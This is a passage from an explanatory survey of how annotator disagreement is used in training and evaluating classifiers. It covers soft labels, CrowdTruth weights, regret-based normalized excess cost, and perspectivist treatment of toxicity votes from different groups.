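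With LLaMA, repeated labelling did better than soft labels on two of the datasets, and the gains were largest where each example had 100 votes. Soft labels still did worse after extra training. Kurniawan and colleagues suspect that large models benefit from seeing one vote at a time because they have more freedom in how they arrive at the distribution, but they did not test this. However, repeated labelling with 100 votes per example makes the training set 100 times larger.

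Two of the methods kept the majority label but gave more weight to examples whose annotators usually voted with the majority. They ranked ninth and tenth of the 13 methods that Kurniawan and colleagues compared with majority voting. This suggests that weighting examples may not improve training, but the evidence is indirect because the weights depend on who voted as well as how lopsided the vote was. For each example, the last-place method used only the vote that the model already rated most likely, which in effect let the model ignore dissent.

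To check the scores against expert opinion, Kurniawan and colleagues asked 18 practising lawyers to compare the methods' outputs on legal problems, two at a time. For the small model, a version of soft accuracy and its single-label equivalent both agreed well with the lawyers' preferences (correlations of 0.80 and 0.79). For LLaMA, no score had a statistically significant correlation, and the highest was 0.54, for the Jensen–Shannon score. The lawyers ranked soft labels first for LLaMA, majority voting fourth and repeated labelling eighth. For the small model, they ranked one of the two agreement-weighted methods third, ahead of both soft labels and repeated labelling. These rankings are shaky because they come from one private dataset with about eight judgments per pair of methods, but they give little support to the idea that repeated labelling produces the outputs experts prefer.

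### Better labels or softer ones?

Two studies from 2026 look more closely at what soft labels contribute. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) left existing models that turn text or images into numbers unchanged and trained only a small network on top, using either majority labels or soft labels. They tuned the settings separately for each kind of label and repeated the final training ten times. The data were 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 votes each, 3,700 texts rated for politeness by an average of 6.7 people, and 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to include many contested ones.

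Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and did not change significantly on the other two datasets. The predictions moved closer to the votes on all three. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but their figures for each dataset imply reductions of 32% for the images, 16% for politeness and 13% for the sentence pairs, an average of about 20%.

They also measured whether the classifier's uncertainty matched the annotators' on the same examples, using entropy, which is zero for a certain answer and highest for an even split. Soft labels increased the correlation between the classifier's entropy and the annotators' by an average of 61%. On the sentence pairs, however, the correlation rose only from 0.13 to 0.28, so even after training on 100 votes per example, the classifier's entropy was a weak predictor of which pairs would divide people.

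A comparison with majority labels from the same votes, like this one, avoids a problem in some older work. Researchers who collect new votes sometimes find that the official label was wrong. The control networks of Peterson and colleagues used the official CIFAR-10 labels, even for the "cat" images that most annotators called a dog or a frog, so their soft labels could have helped just by correcting mistakes.

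Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separate the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They used digit images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, and from a synthetic set in which a program blends two digits into an ambiguous one. They recruited 480 people, and an average of six per image answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. In the main version of the soft labels, an "unsure" counted as half a "yes". The majority label from these answers differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the synthetic ones.

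They then trained each of three small networks separately on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels, and tested every version against the new majority labels. The table gives the range of accuracy gains across the three networks, in percentage points. "Contested" images are those on which annotators disagreed.

| Test images | Gain from new majority labels | Further gain from soft labels |
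|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, contested | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Synthetic, unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Synthetic, contested | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Correcting the labels explains most of the improvement on synthetic images that annotators labeled unanimously, where the program's labels were often plainly wrong. Elsewhere, soft labels usually contributed more. However, many of the gains on MNIST are small compared with the variation between training runs, and Pavlovic and colleagues consider the improvement in predicted probabilities the larger benefit. For the most capable of the three networks, the KL divergence on contested MNIST images fell from 2.21 with the original labels to 1.66 with the new majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. Networks trained on soft labels were also less confident about images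 people were unsure about. On MNIST, the correlation between network confidence and human uncertainty was between −0.62 and −0.71 for soft labels, compared with −0.34 to −0.47 for majority labels.

This is good evidence that soft labels do more than correct bad labels, and that six careful annotators per image can be enough. But it comes from tiny networks and pictures of digits, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that the results hold for natural photographs, medical images or text.

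Their data also show that the majority reading can differ from what the writer intended. If someone means to write a 7 and most people read it as a 1, the original MNIST label is "7" and the new majority label is "1". The distribution is the correct target only when the goal is to predict what people would say. For a bank reading the amount on a cheque, the right answer is the digit the writer intended, even if most annotators read it differently.

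### Matching people and deciding well

Kang and Mussmann object that soft scores measure whether a classifier's probabilities match the human distribution, not whether its decisions are good. They base this objection on the fact that a moderator must either delete a comment or keep it. Suppose 60% of annotators call a comment toxic. One classifier predicts 45% and another predicts 95%, and both delete a comment when the prediction is above 50%. The first wrongly keeps the comment and the second correctly deletes it, yet the first has the higher soft accuracy (0.85 versus 0.65).

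Defenders of soft labels can answer that closely matching the vote distribution limits the cost of mistakes. A prediction falls on the wrong side of 50% only if its error is at least the distance between the vote share and 50%. The vote margin is twice that distance, so if the cost of a mistake is the vote margin, one of the costs that Kang and Mussmann use, that cost is at most twice the prediction error. The first classifier missed by 15 points, so its mistake could have cost at most 0.3, and it cost 0.2. By this standard, a close match is sufficient for good decisions but not necessary, since the second classifier matches the votes badly and still decides correctly.

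The extra information in a distribution is useful when the costs of mistakes change. Kang and Mussmann credit Elkan (2001) with showing that the best cut-off for a decision depends on the costs of the two kinds of mistake. If leaving up a toxic comment is three times as bad as deleting a harmless one, a site should delete any comment whose predicted probability of being toxic is above 25%. If deleting a harmless comment is three times as bad, the cut-off is 75%. A comment with a prediction of 60% would be deleted on the first site and kept on the second. Both sites could use the same classifier without retraining it, which would not work if it only labelled comments "toxic" or "not toxic". Singh and colleagues argue that an honest "60% confident" is worth more than a false claim of certainty. This is most plausible when someone acts on the difference, for instance by sending doubtful comments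 to a human moderator.

This advantage disappears when a site needs only one fixed decision. If the cost is the vote margin, soft-label training and cost-weighted training have the same decision boundary in the ideal case. With limited data, a classifier trained on soft labels may also devote some of its capacity to distinguishing 80% from 90%, which changes no decision at a cut-off of 50%.

The reply also depends on treating a share of votes as the probability that a comment is toxic. If each comment has one true label, a 6–4 vote can make it 94% likely that the comment is toxic, and a site with a cut-off of 75% should delete it. If the 60/40 split is itself the correct label, the same site should leave the comment up. Predicting the vote more accurately cannot show which view is right, because they differ only in how they interpret the votes.

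## Disagreement as the cost of a mistake

Annotators' votes can also change how much a classifier's mistakes count. The classifier still gives one answer per comment, but a wrong answer counts heavily where annotators agreed and lightly where they split.

### CrowdTruth: weighting by clarity

An early version of this idea is CrowdTruth, a method for collecting and scoring labels from crowd workers. *CrowdTruth Measures for Language Ambiguity* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, 2015) applied it to 902 sentences from medical abstracts. For each sentence, 10 to 15 online workers chose which of 12 relations, such as "treat", "cause" or "diagnose", held between two marked medical terms. They could choose several relations, and could also answer "other" or "none".

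One sentence reads "If TB is a concern, a PPD is performed" (a PPD is a skin test for tuberculosis). Seven workers chose "diagnose", three "treat", three "associated with", one "prevent" and one "other". To get the sentence-relation score of "diagnose", divide its votes by the square root of the sum of all the squared vote counts:

7 / √(7² + 3² + 3² + 1² + 1²) = 7 / 8.3 = 0.84.

The score for "treat" is 3/8.3, or 0.36. A relation's score is the cosine of the angle between the vector of vote counts and a vector in which every vote went to that relation. It is 1 if workers chose only that relation and 0 if nobody chose it.

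The score can be much higher than a relation's share of the votes. "Diagnose" received only 47% of the choices. If workers divide evenly between two relations, both score 0.71. This suits a task in which a sentence can express two relations at once, but it also means that a relation can score high without a majority.

Dumitrache and colleagues used the scores to train a classifier to detect the "cause" relation. Each training sentence had a signed weight, whose sign gave the label and whose size gave the confidence. They rescaled scores above a threshold of 0.5 to the range from 0.85 to 1, and scores below it to the range from −1 to −0.85, so 0.84 became 0.95 and 0.36 became −0.89. They chose these narrow ranges because the raw scores had weakened the positive examples too much compared with the experts' plain labels. As a result, the clearest sentence had only about 18% more weight than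 the least clear one.

A longer version of the work, *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (2017), describes a simpler conversion. Scores above the threshold stay the same, and scores below it are reduced by 1, so 0.36 becomes −0.64. The clearest sentence can then have twice the weight of the least clear one. But both papers report identical results for "cause", so it is uncertain which weights produced them.

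Those results compare the F1 scores of a classifier trained on the crowd's weighted labels and one trained on expert labels. The experts were medical students, and one student judged each sentence. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that express the relation) and recall (the share of sentences expressing the relation that the classifier flags). The crowd-trained classifier had an F1 of 0.642 and the expert-trained one 0.638. Dumitrache and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.016) and conclude that crowd data are at least as good as expert data.

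That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the significance test compares how many sentences each classifier got right, not their F1 scores. The crowd-trained classifier had a precision of 0.565 and a recall of 0.743, while the expert-trained one had 0.672 and about 0.60. For every 100 sentences that express a cause, the crowd-trained classifier would make about 83 mistakes (26 missed and 57 false alarms) and the expert-trained one about 69 (40 missed and 29 false alarms), so the significant difference probably favours the expert-trained classifier. For the "treat" relation, the F1 scores were 0.854 for the crowd-trained classifier and 0.832 for the expert-trained one, and the difference was not significant. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the weights, since the crowd data also had many more annotators per sentence.

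Dumitrache and colleagues used the scores in evaluation too. A sentence at or above the threshold gets its sentence-relation score, s, as its weight, and any other sentence gets 1 − s. Then

weighted precision = weight of correctly flagged sentences / weight of all flagged sentences,

weighted recall = weight of correctly flagged sentences / weight of all sentences that express the relation.

The F1 score computed from these rises from 0.642 to 0.687 for the crowd-trained classifier and from 0.638 to 0.658 for the expert-trained one. The score rose for every classifier tested, which the researchers take as evidence that machines, like people, make most of their mistakes on unclear sentences.

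When Dumitrache and colleagues score the annotators' labels instead of a classifier, part of the improvement from weighting is automatic. Weighting raises the F1 of the crowd's labels at a threshold of 0.5 from 0.838 to 0.933, but raises the experts' F1 only from 0.844 to 0.861. Unlike the experts' labels, the crowd's labels come from the same scores as the weights, so the crowd's errors tend to fall near the threshold, where the weights are lowest.

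The longer version changes the weighting so that a sentence gets the weight s if the reference label is positive and 1 − s if it is negative, regardless of which label the crowd favored. If the crowd gives a sentence a score of 0.9 but the reference label is negative, a false alarm on it has a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.9. This reduces the penalty for making the same mistake as the crowd, which is reasonable if the crowd's mistake shows that the sentence is misleading, but too lenient if the crowd lacked medical knowledge.

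### Regret and the signed cost

CrowdTruth's weights measure how clearly a sentence expresses a relation, but nothing in the method connects them to the consequences of a mistake. Kang and Mussmann start from the consequences. They treat classification as a contextual bandit, a standard model in which a system sees a case, chooses an action and receives a reward. With two actions, such as deleting a comment (+1) and keeping it (−1), each comment has two rewards, r(+) and r(−). The signed cost is the difference between them:

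Δ = r(+) − r(−).

Regret is the reward of the better action minus the reward of the chosen one. If Δ is positive, deleting is better. A classifier that deletes the comment has no regret, and one that keeps it loses r(+) − r(−), which is Δ. If Δ is negative, keeping is better, and deleting loses −Δ. In both cases,

regret = |Δ| if the decision differs from the sign of Δ, and 0 otherwise.

The problem now looks like ordinary classification. The sign of Δ is the label, and the unsigned cost |Δ| is the penalty for getting that label wrong.

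Regret measures how well a bank chose among the applicants it had, not how much money it made. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) discusses an example in which a bank earns 1 by lending to someone who repays, loses 5 by lending to someone who defaults, and earns nothing by refusing a loan. If "approve" is the positive action, Δ is +1 for a good customer and −5 for a bad one. Suppose one bank has two good and two bad applicants and approves one of each, for a total of 1 − 5 = −4. Another bank approves four good applicants and earns 4. The most they could have earned from their applicants was 2 and 4, so their regrets are 6 and 0. Their earnings differ by 8, but their regrets differ by only 6.

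Elkan points out that measuring costs from different baselines gives wrong totals, and recommends measuring all benefits from a single baseline. Decisions based on Δ, the difference between an example's two rewards, avoid this problem because adding the same amount to both rewards leaves Δ unchanged.

Scott (2011) had already set out the same kind of cost in *Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs*. The classifier predicts whether a number Z is above a threshold γ, and a mistake costs |Z − γ|. In Scott's example, a charity decides who should get a letter that costs 32 cents to send. Not writing to someone who would have given $20 costs $19.68, and writing to someone who gives nothing costs 32 cents. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) applies the same reduction to choosing who should receive a treatment,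 with the sign of each person's estimated benefit as the label and its size as the weight.

In these examples, Δ comes from donations or measured outcomes. When no such record exists, Kang and Mussmann define Δ from votes. The mathematics of regret is correct for any Δ, so it can't show that votes are a good way to define Δ.

### Normalized excess cost

A total regret is hard to interpret on its own, so Kang and Mussmann divide it by the regret of a classifier that gets everything wrong. The result is normalized excess cost:

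NEC = (sum of |Δ| over the misclassified examples) / (sum of |Δ| over all examples).

It runs from 0 for a perfect classifier to 1 for one that is always wrong, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. If every example has the same cost c, and the classifier misclassifies k of n examples, then

NEC = kc / nc = k/n,

which is the error rate. The same cancellation makes the unit of cost irrelevant. Doubling every Δ, or using logarithms to base 2 instead of natural ones, changes nothing.

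The error rate divided by NEC equals the average cost of all examples divided by the average cost of the misclassified ones. A ratio of 3 means that the average misclassified example is a third as costly as the average example. Rewarding correct decisions as well as penalising wrong ones adds no information. Scott shows that if a correct decision gains |Δ| and a wrong one loses |Δ|, the average loss is twice the average regret minus a constant, so both measures rank classifiers in the same order.

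### Why the sign matters

The unsigned cost alone does not identify the right answer. Unanimous votes of 10–0 and 0–10 have the same |Δ|, although one is for deleting the comment and the other is for keeping it. A developer who stores the unsigned cost must therefore also store a label. Scott notes that if the label is the sign of Δ, the pair contains the same information as Δ.

The size of the vote margin can be a misleading cost when the official label doesn't come from the annotators' votes. For example, one CIFAR-10 image has the official label "cat", but only 4% of annotators chose "cat". For the question "cat or not?", the vote margin is 0.04 − 0.96 = −0.92. If a developer drops the minus sign and uses 0.92 as the cost of contradicting the official label, a classifier that answers "not a cat" incurs nearly the maximum penalty for agreeing with 96% of the annotators.

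The costs must also keep their signs when they are averaged. If two annotators rate a comment 7 and 1 on a seven-point scale, their signed costs are +3 and −3, and the average of zero correctly reflects the split. The unsigned costs average to 3, the same as if both annotators had been certain of the same answer.

The sign of the vote margin matters again when a classifier can't tell examples apart. Suppose three comments look identical to it, one with a 10–0 vote for "toxic" and two with 4–6 votes. Two of the three majority labels are "not toxic". But if a mistake costs the vote margin, answering "not toxic" for all three costs 1.0, while answering "toxic" costs only 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Scott proves that, in general, the best answer is the sign of the average signed cost. Here the average is (1.0 − 0.2 − 0.2)/3 = 0.2, which is positive, so the best answer is "toxic".

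### Turning votes into costs

Kang and Mussmann's default for votes is the smoothed log-odds. They also try the vote margin and a cost based on entropy. With y "yes" votes, n "no" votes and p the share of "yes" votes, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The cost, 1 − H(p), runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. This cost is unsigned, so the label has to come from the majority.

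The table shows an example test set of three comments with votes of 10–0, 8–2 and 6–4. It gives the cost of misclassifying each comment, and the NEC of a classifier that gets only the 6–4 comment wrong.

| Conversion | Formula | 10–0 | 8–2 | 6–4 | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed log-odds | Δ = ln((y + 1)/(n + 1)) | 2.40 | 1.10 | 0.34 | 8.8% |
| Vote margin | Δ = (y − n)/(y + n) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 11.1% |
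| Entropy | unsigned cost = 1 − H(p) | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 2.2% |

The log-odds figure, for example, is 0.34/(2.40 + 1.10 + 0.34). The error rate is 33% in every row. If the classifier got only the 10–0 comment wrong instead, the error rate would still be 33%, but NEC would be 63% with log-odds, 56% with the margin and 77% with entropy.

Entropy lowers the cost of mistakes on contested comments far more than the other two conversions do. Near an even split, 1 − H(p) is roughly 0.72 times the square of the vote margin, so halving the margin cuts the cost to a quarter. Kang and Mussmann's entropy formula gives ambiguous cases less weight than log-odds does, although they write that it gives them more. They calculate entropy from the smoothed share of "yes" votes, (y + 1)/(y + n + 2), which changes the 2.2% to 2.5%.

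The vote margin has the most direct interpretation. Suppose the reward for an answer is the share of annotators who gave it. "Yes" then has a reward of p and "no" has a reward of 1 − p, so

Δ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is the vote margin. Put another way, siding with the majority contradicts a share 1 − p of the annotators, and siding with the minority contradicts a share p. The cost is the extra share of annotators whom the wrong answer contradicts. On the 6–4 comment, any answer contradicts at least four people. The minority answer contradicts six, so the mistake costs two people out of ten, or 0.2.

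Counting votes in the three-comment example confirms this. The best possible classifier contradicts 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 of the 30 votes, and the worst contradicts 10 + 8 + 6 = 24, so 18 contradictions are avoidable. The classifier that misses only the 6–4 comment contradicts 0 + 2 + 6 = 8 votes. It therefore makes 2 of the 18 avoidable contradictions, or 11.1%.

This interpretation counts every annotator equally, however strongly they feel. A reader whom a comment would drive off the site counts no more than one who hardly cares. Majority voting in elections has the same limitation. Schmitz and Tröger (2012), in *The (sub-)optimality of the majority rule*, find that among rules that treat voters alike and give them no reason to vote insincerely, majority voting maximizes expected welfare in many settings but not all. Annotators' labels are a less direct measure of welfare than votes, since annotators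 usually aren't the people the decision affects.

The log-odds has no comparable derivation as a reward. Kang and Mussmann justify it by three mathematical properties. It is symmetric around zero, it grows with the distance from an even split, and it has no upper limit. The vote margin also has the first two properties, and it is unclear why a cost should have no upper limit.

### The effect of the number of votes

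Unlike the vote margin, the smoothed log-odds depends on how many people voted. It is ln 4 = 1.39 for a 3–0 vote, ln 11 = 2.40 for 10–0 and ln 101 = 4.62 for 100–0. The number of votes matters less when the vote is split. A 6–4 vote gives 0.34 and a 60–40 vote gives 0.40, and adding more votes in the same proportion cannot raise the cost above 0.41.

The dependence comes from the smoothing, which adds one imaginary vote to each side to keep the logarithm finite when nobody dissents. If all vote shares were equally likely beforehand, the smoothed share is also a sensible estimate of the chance that the next annotator votes "yes". That chance is 4/5 after a 3–0 vote and 101/102 after 100–0. The Dawid–Skene analysis instead uses the odds that a hidden label is "yes". With annotators who are 80% accurate, the log-odds of the hidden label after a 10–0 vote is 13.9, compared with 2.4 for the next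 vote.

Treating 100–0 as stronger than 3–0 makes sense when estimating agreement but is harder to defend when setting a cost, because a comment does not become more harmful when more people rate it. A developer can see the smoothing as caution, since a mistake counts less when there is little evidence about how much it matters. But the smoothing strongly affects NEC in a dataset such as Civil Comments, where the number of raters varies widely. A 100–0 comment counts more than three times as much as a 3–0 comment.

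When two comments have different numbers of votes, the choice of conversion can even reverse the order of their costs. Smoothed log-odds gives a 9–1 vote a higher cost than a 3–0 vote (ln 5 = 1.61 versus 1.39), but the vote margin gives it a lower cost (0.8 versus 1.0). When every example has the same number of votes, all three conversions put the costs in the same order. Kang and Mussmann's smoothed version of entropy also depends on the number of votes, giving 0.28 for 3–0 and 0.92 for 100–0.

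### Costs without votes

Some labels come from a measurement instead of a vote. For these, Kang and Mussmann use the distance to the cut-off,

Δ = z − τ,

where z is the measurement and τ the threshold. In American health survey data, they label patients as having high blood pressure if their systolic pressure, the higher of the two standard readings, is above 130. A patient at 180 has a signed cost of 50 and one at 132 has a signed cost of 2, so missing the first counts 25 times as much. They also try squaring the distance, which raises the ratio to 625. Scott's charity example has the same form, but there the distance is an actual sum of money. For blood pressure, it stands in for medical harm, which need not grow in proportion to the reading.

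The vote margin is a special case of this conversion. If z is the share p of "yes" votes and τ is 0.5, the distance is p − 0.5, which is half the margin and so gives the same NEC.

With a single annotator, the signed cost is

Δ = rating − midpoint of the scale.

Kang and Mussmann apply this to plant photographs that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated from 1 for "indisputably wild" to 7 for "indisputably cultivated". They reverse the subtraction to 4 − rating so that wild plants get the positive sign. A photograph rated 4 has zero cost and drops out of NEC. A mistake on a 7 costs three times as much as a mistake on a 5, whereas on a five-point scale the highest cost is twice the lowest nonzero one. The number of points on the rating scale affects the costs even if the annotator's opinion is the same.

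A newer benchmark combines the number of annotators with their confidence. Ravi, Bargum and colleagues (2026), in *Social Signal Bench*, asked at least three trained raters to mark signals such as hesitation or skepticism in recorded conversations, and to state whether their confidence was low, medium or high. If n raters mark a signal at a given moment, its weight is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ,

where a is their average confidence, with low, medium and high counting as 0.33, 0.66 and 1. One rater with low confidence gives a weight of 0.33, and three such raters together give 0.70. Their score, which builds on CrowdTruth, also gives partial credit for predicting a related signal. Without partial credit and with equal weights, it becomes the ordinary F1 calculated over all labels together, much as NEC becomes the error rate.

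These weights don't account for dissent. If one of three raters marks skepticism with high confidence and the others leave it out, the weight is 1, the same as if all three had marked it with high confidence. A majority vote would record "no skepticism". Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that their weights measure positive evidence, not consensus. This approach makes sense if raters often overlook subtle signals, but it gives full weight to one confident rater's mistake. The weights had a modest effect. Setting them all to 1 left the leading model's score at 44.0 and raised the other models' scores by at most 2.1 points.

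### What the costs assume

With any of the three vote conversions, NEC measures harm only if annotators agree more on the comments that matter more. In their summary for the conference, Kang and Mussmann contrast a clearly hateful comment with a borderline joke, and argue that missing the hateful one does more damage. The more obvious comment is also the more harmful one in that pair, but not when the schoolyard insult is compared with the veiled threat. The assumption also fails if the dissenting votes are errors. The vote margin doesn't need this assumption if the goal is only to contradict as few annotators as possible, because it measures that directly. When the cost comes from a measurement instead of votes, importance has to increase with distance from the cut-off, and when it comes from a rating, importance has to increase with one annotator's confidence.

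Kang and Mussmann defend approximate costs by arguing that NEC remains more informative than the error rate as long as the costs are in the right order. This claim is too strong, because NEC adds costs together and so depends on their sizes. Suppose mistakes on the 10–0, 8–2 and 6–4 comments really cost 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The vote margins of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 are in the right order. One classifier misses only the 10–0 comment, at a real cost of 1.0, and another misses the other two, at a real cost of 1.7. With vote margins as costs, the second classifier has the lower NEC (44% versus 56%), although the first has the lower real cost and the lower error rate (33% versus 67%).

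Ranking mistakes correctly by seriousness is enough to compare two classifiers when they make the same number of mistakes and each mistake by one can be paired with a less serious mistake by the other. Otherwise, every conversion must also get the proportions roughly right. When vote counts differ, log-odds is suitable only if a 9–1 comment should also count more than a 3–0 one. Ratings are suitable only if the steps on the scale are about equal in size.

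The vote conversions also treat the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Keeping a comment that annotators called toxic by 8–2 is penalized the same as deleting one that they called harmless by 8–2. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) objects to accuracy on the same ground, noting that in criminal sentencing it equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. Distance to a threshold has the same problem, unless the distance is already in units of real cost. With a blood pressure cut-off of 130, missing a patient at 170 counts the same as raising a false alarm about one at 90.

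In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent transaction can cost a bank far more than refusing a legitimate one. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the transaction, it loses the whole amount to fraud or earns 2% of a legitimate purchase. For a $1,000 transaction, approving a fraudulent one therefore leaves the bank $1,020 worse off than refusing it, and refusing a legitimate one leaves it $40 worse off than approving it.

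Kang and Mussmann's framework can accommodate unequal costs, because Δ can be any difference in rewards. If contradicting an annotator who voted "toxic" is three times as bad as contradicting one who voted "not toxic", the signed cost becomes

Δ = 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1.

A 6–4 vote now gives 1.4, and a 4–6 vote gives 0.6. Because 0.6 is still positive, the right decision is to delete the comment even though most annotators considered it harmless. The sign changes at p = 25%, the same cut-off that Elkan's rule gives for a predicted probability. The votes don't determine the factor of three, so someone still has to choose it.

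Finally, vote and rating conversions need annotators suited to the classifier's purpose. In the CrowdTruth experiment, the medical students tended to see a causal relation wherever they knew one existed, even if the sentence did not state it. Crowd workers more often attached a relation to the wrong pair of terms. Which group's agreement should set the cost depends on whether the classifier should identify what a sentence states or what is medically true. A threshold conversion needs no annotators, but it needs a suitable cut-off and an accurate measurement.

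In toxicity labeling, the choice of annotators can change which decision counts as a mistake. Suppose a comment insults a minority, and everyone in that group considers it toxic while nobody else does. If two of ten annotators belong to the group, the vote is 2–8, the label is "not toxic", and deleting the comment is a mistake with a cost of 0.6. If five belong to it, the vote is 5–5 and both decisions have a cost of 0. If eight do, the label is "toxic" and keeping the comment has a cost of 0.6. Kang and Mussmann warn that developers could use low costs to excuse poor performance on examples that affect underrepresented groups. They recommend recruiting a diverse pool of annotators, reporting who was in it, and checking whether low agreement is concentrated on examples about a particular group.

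## Disagreement as the views of different people

The vote margin does not show who voted which way. A 6–4 vote therefore leads to the same cost whether all ten annotators found the comment hard to judge or two groups gave firm and opposite answers. In the second case, the comment may not be ambiguous, and a low cost mostly discounts the smaller group's view.

Perspectivism is the view that datasets should preserve such differences instead of merging them into one label. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile distinguish weak perspectivists, who collect many opinions on each example but may still reduce them to one label, from strong perspectivists, who keep all the labels through training and testing. They object that using majority labels presents the larger group's opinion as objective, and add that a majority label may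 not represent anyone well. When 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images.

By these definitions, vote-based costs fall somewhere in between. They preserve how far the annotators split, but not which annotators were on which side.

### When the same people keep losing the vote

Suppose ten annotators, four of whom belong to a minority, judge three comments about that minority. The table shows how many annotators in each group vote "toxic" and the vote margin for each group and for all ten.

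| Comment | "Toxic" votes, targeted group | "Toxic" votes, others | Margin, all ten | Margin, targeted group | Margin, others | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veiled insult | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | −0.2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Crude joke | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Garbled remark | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The veiled insult is labeled "not toxic", so keeping it has a cost of 0 and deleting it has a cost of 0.2, although all four members of the targeted group want it deleted. Separate margins show that each group was unanimous. Keeping the comment has the maximum cost of 1.0 for the targeted group, and deleting it has the same cost for the others. If the two groups count equally, keeping and deleting the comment have equal costs.

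The joke and the remark both have a 6–4 vote for "toxic" and a cost of 0.2, so a classifier that keeps 100 such jokes has the same normalized excess cost (NEC) as one that keeps 100 such remarks. But the first classifier contradicts all 400 of the targeted group's votes, while the second contradicts only 200 of 400.

The overall margin is an average of the group margins, weighted by how many annotators each group has. For the veiled insult, that is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−1.0) = −0.2. A developer who uses the overall margin is therefore weighting the groups, perhaps without noticing. Separate averages make the weights visible, but the developer still has to choose them. Deleting the veiled insult is the right decision only if the targeted group gets more than half the total weight.

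Separate averages are also noisier, because each one comes from fewer people, and a group of four can easily look unanimous by chance.

### Who disagrees about toxicity

Real groups are less uniform than the ones in this example. In the first of two studies reported in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 social media posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five contained swearing and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. Participants also answered questions about their identity and beliefs.

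Sap and colleagues found that Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white participants gave them 3.59. Ratings varied much more with participants' beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), and people who thought hate speech does serious harm found them more offensive (0.45). Ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly between Black and white participants, but their correlation with racist beliefs was −0.57.

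The second study was closer to ordinary dataset labelling. It had 173 annotators and 571 posts, and each post got ratings from two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. Racist beliefs were again linked to lower ratings of anti-Black posts, though more weakly. Conservative annotators were more likely to rate posts in African American English as offensive or racist. The annotators' race had no detectable effect on those ratings.

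These results support the perspectivist claim that disagreement about toxicity is partly systematic. But if consistent disagreement were enough reason to count a group's views separately, people who endorse racist beliefs would qualify too, since they differ from other annotators more reliably than Black annotators differ from white ones. Perspectivists therefore need a further reason to give some groups more weight than they would get from their numbers alone.

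Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that members of a targeted group are usually the best judges of whether a statement harms it, because they bear the harm and have relevant experience. They acknowledge that not everyone shares this normative stance, but argue that a stated priority is easier to contest than one left implicit in a majority vote.

### Scoring a classifier against each person

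Scoring classifiers against individual annotators also shows how many opinions a majority label overrides. Because an annotator's recorded vote may be a slip, *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) first estimated the answer each person would give most often if asked repeatedly. For the Civil Comments data, it based these estimates on about 100,000 cases in which an annotator rated the same comment more than once.

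ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic example above a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A popular model from the Jigsaw competition had a ROC AUC of 0.97 against majority labels but only 0.73 against individuals' stable views.

Even an imaginary classifier that always gave the majority label scored 0.73. It matched only 49% of the stable "toxic" judgments, so about half of them came from people in the minority. Together, these figures imply that it contradicted only about 3% of the "not toxic" judgments, so most of the judgments that the majority label overrides are "toxic" ones. The drop was much smaller on questions with clearer answers. The same classifier had an accuracy of 91% on the CIFAR-10H photographs and 99.7% on a task about which meaning of a word a sentence uses.

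A toxicity classifier that ranked comments by their share of "toxic" votes, instead of only answering yes or no, could score above the 0.73 that Gordon and colleagues treat as the maximum on this measure. But their main point holds for the final decision to keep or delete a comment, where the best a classifier can do is side with the majority, which still leaves many people dissatisfied.

NEC counts only avoidable contradictions, so it gives that imaginary classifier a perfect score of 0. This is a fair way to score the classifier, which can't agree with both sides, but it doesn't measure how many of a site's users will object.

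Much of the dispute over contested examples comes from this difference. Gordon and colleagues oppose removing them from a dataset or giving them less weight, because users still hold the outvoted opinions and the classifier will still have to classify such comments after release. This objection is stronger against removal than against weighting. A low cost on a comment with a 6–4 vote correctly reflects that either label would satisfy a similar number of people. But it doesn't reflect whether the four who lose the vote are the same people each time or how badly the decision affects them. Gordon and colleagues accept that some errors cost more than others, and suggest that future scores could use a separate cost for each annotator and decision.

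### Modelling the annotators

Several research teams have built classifiers that predict what particular people would say, and combine the answers only at the end.

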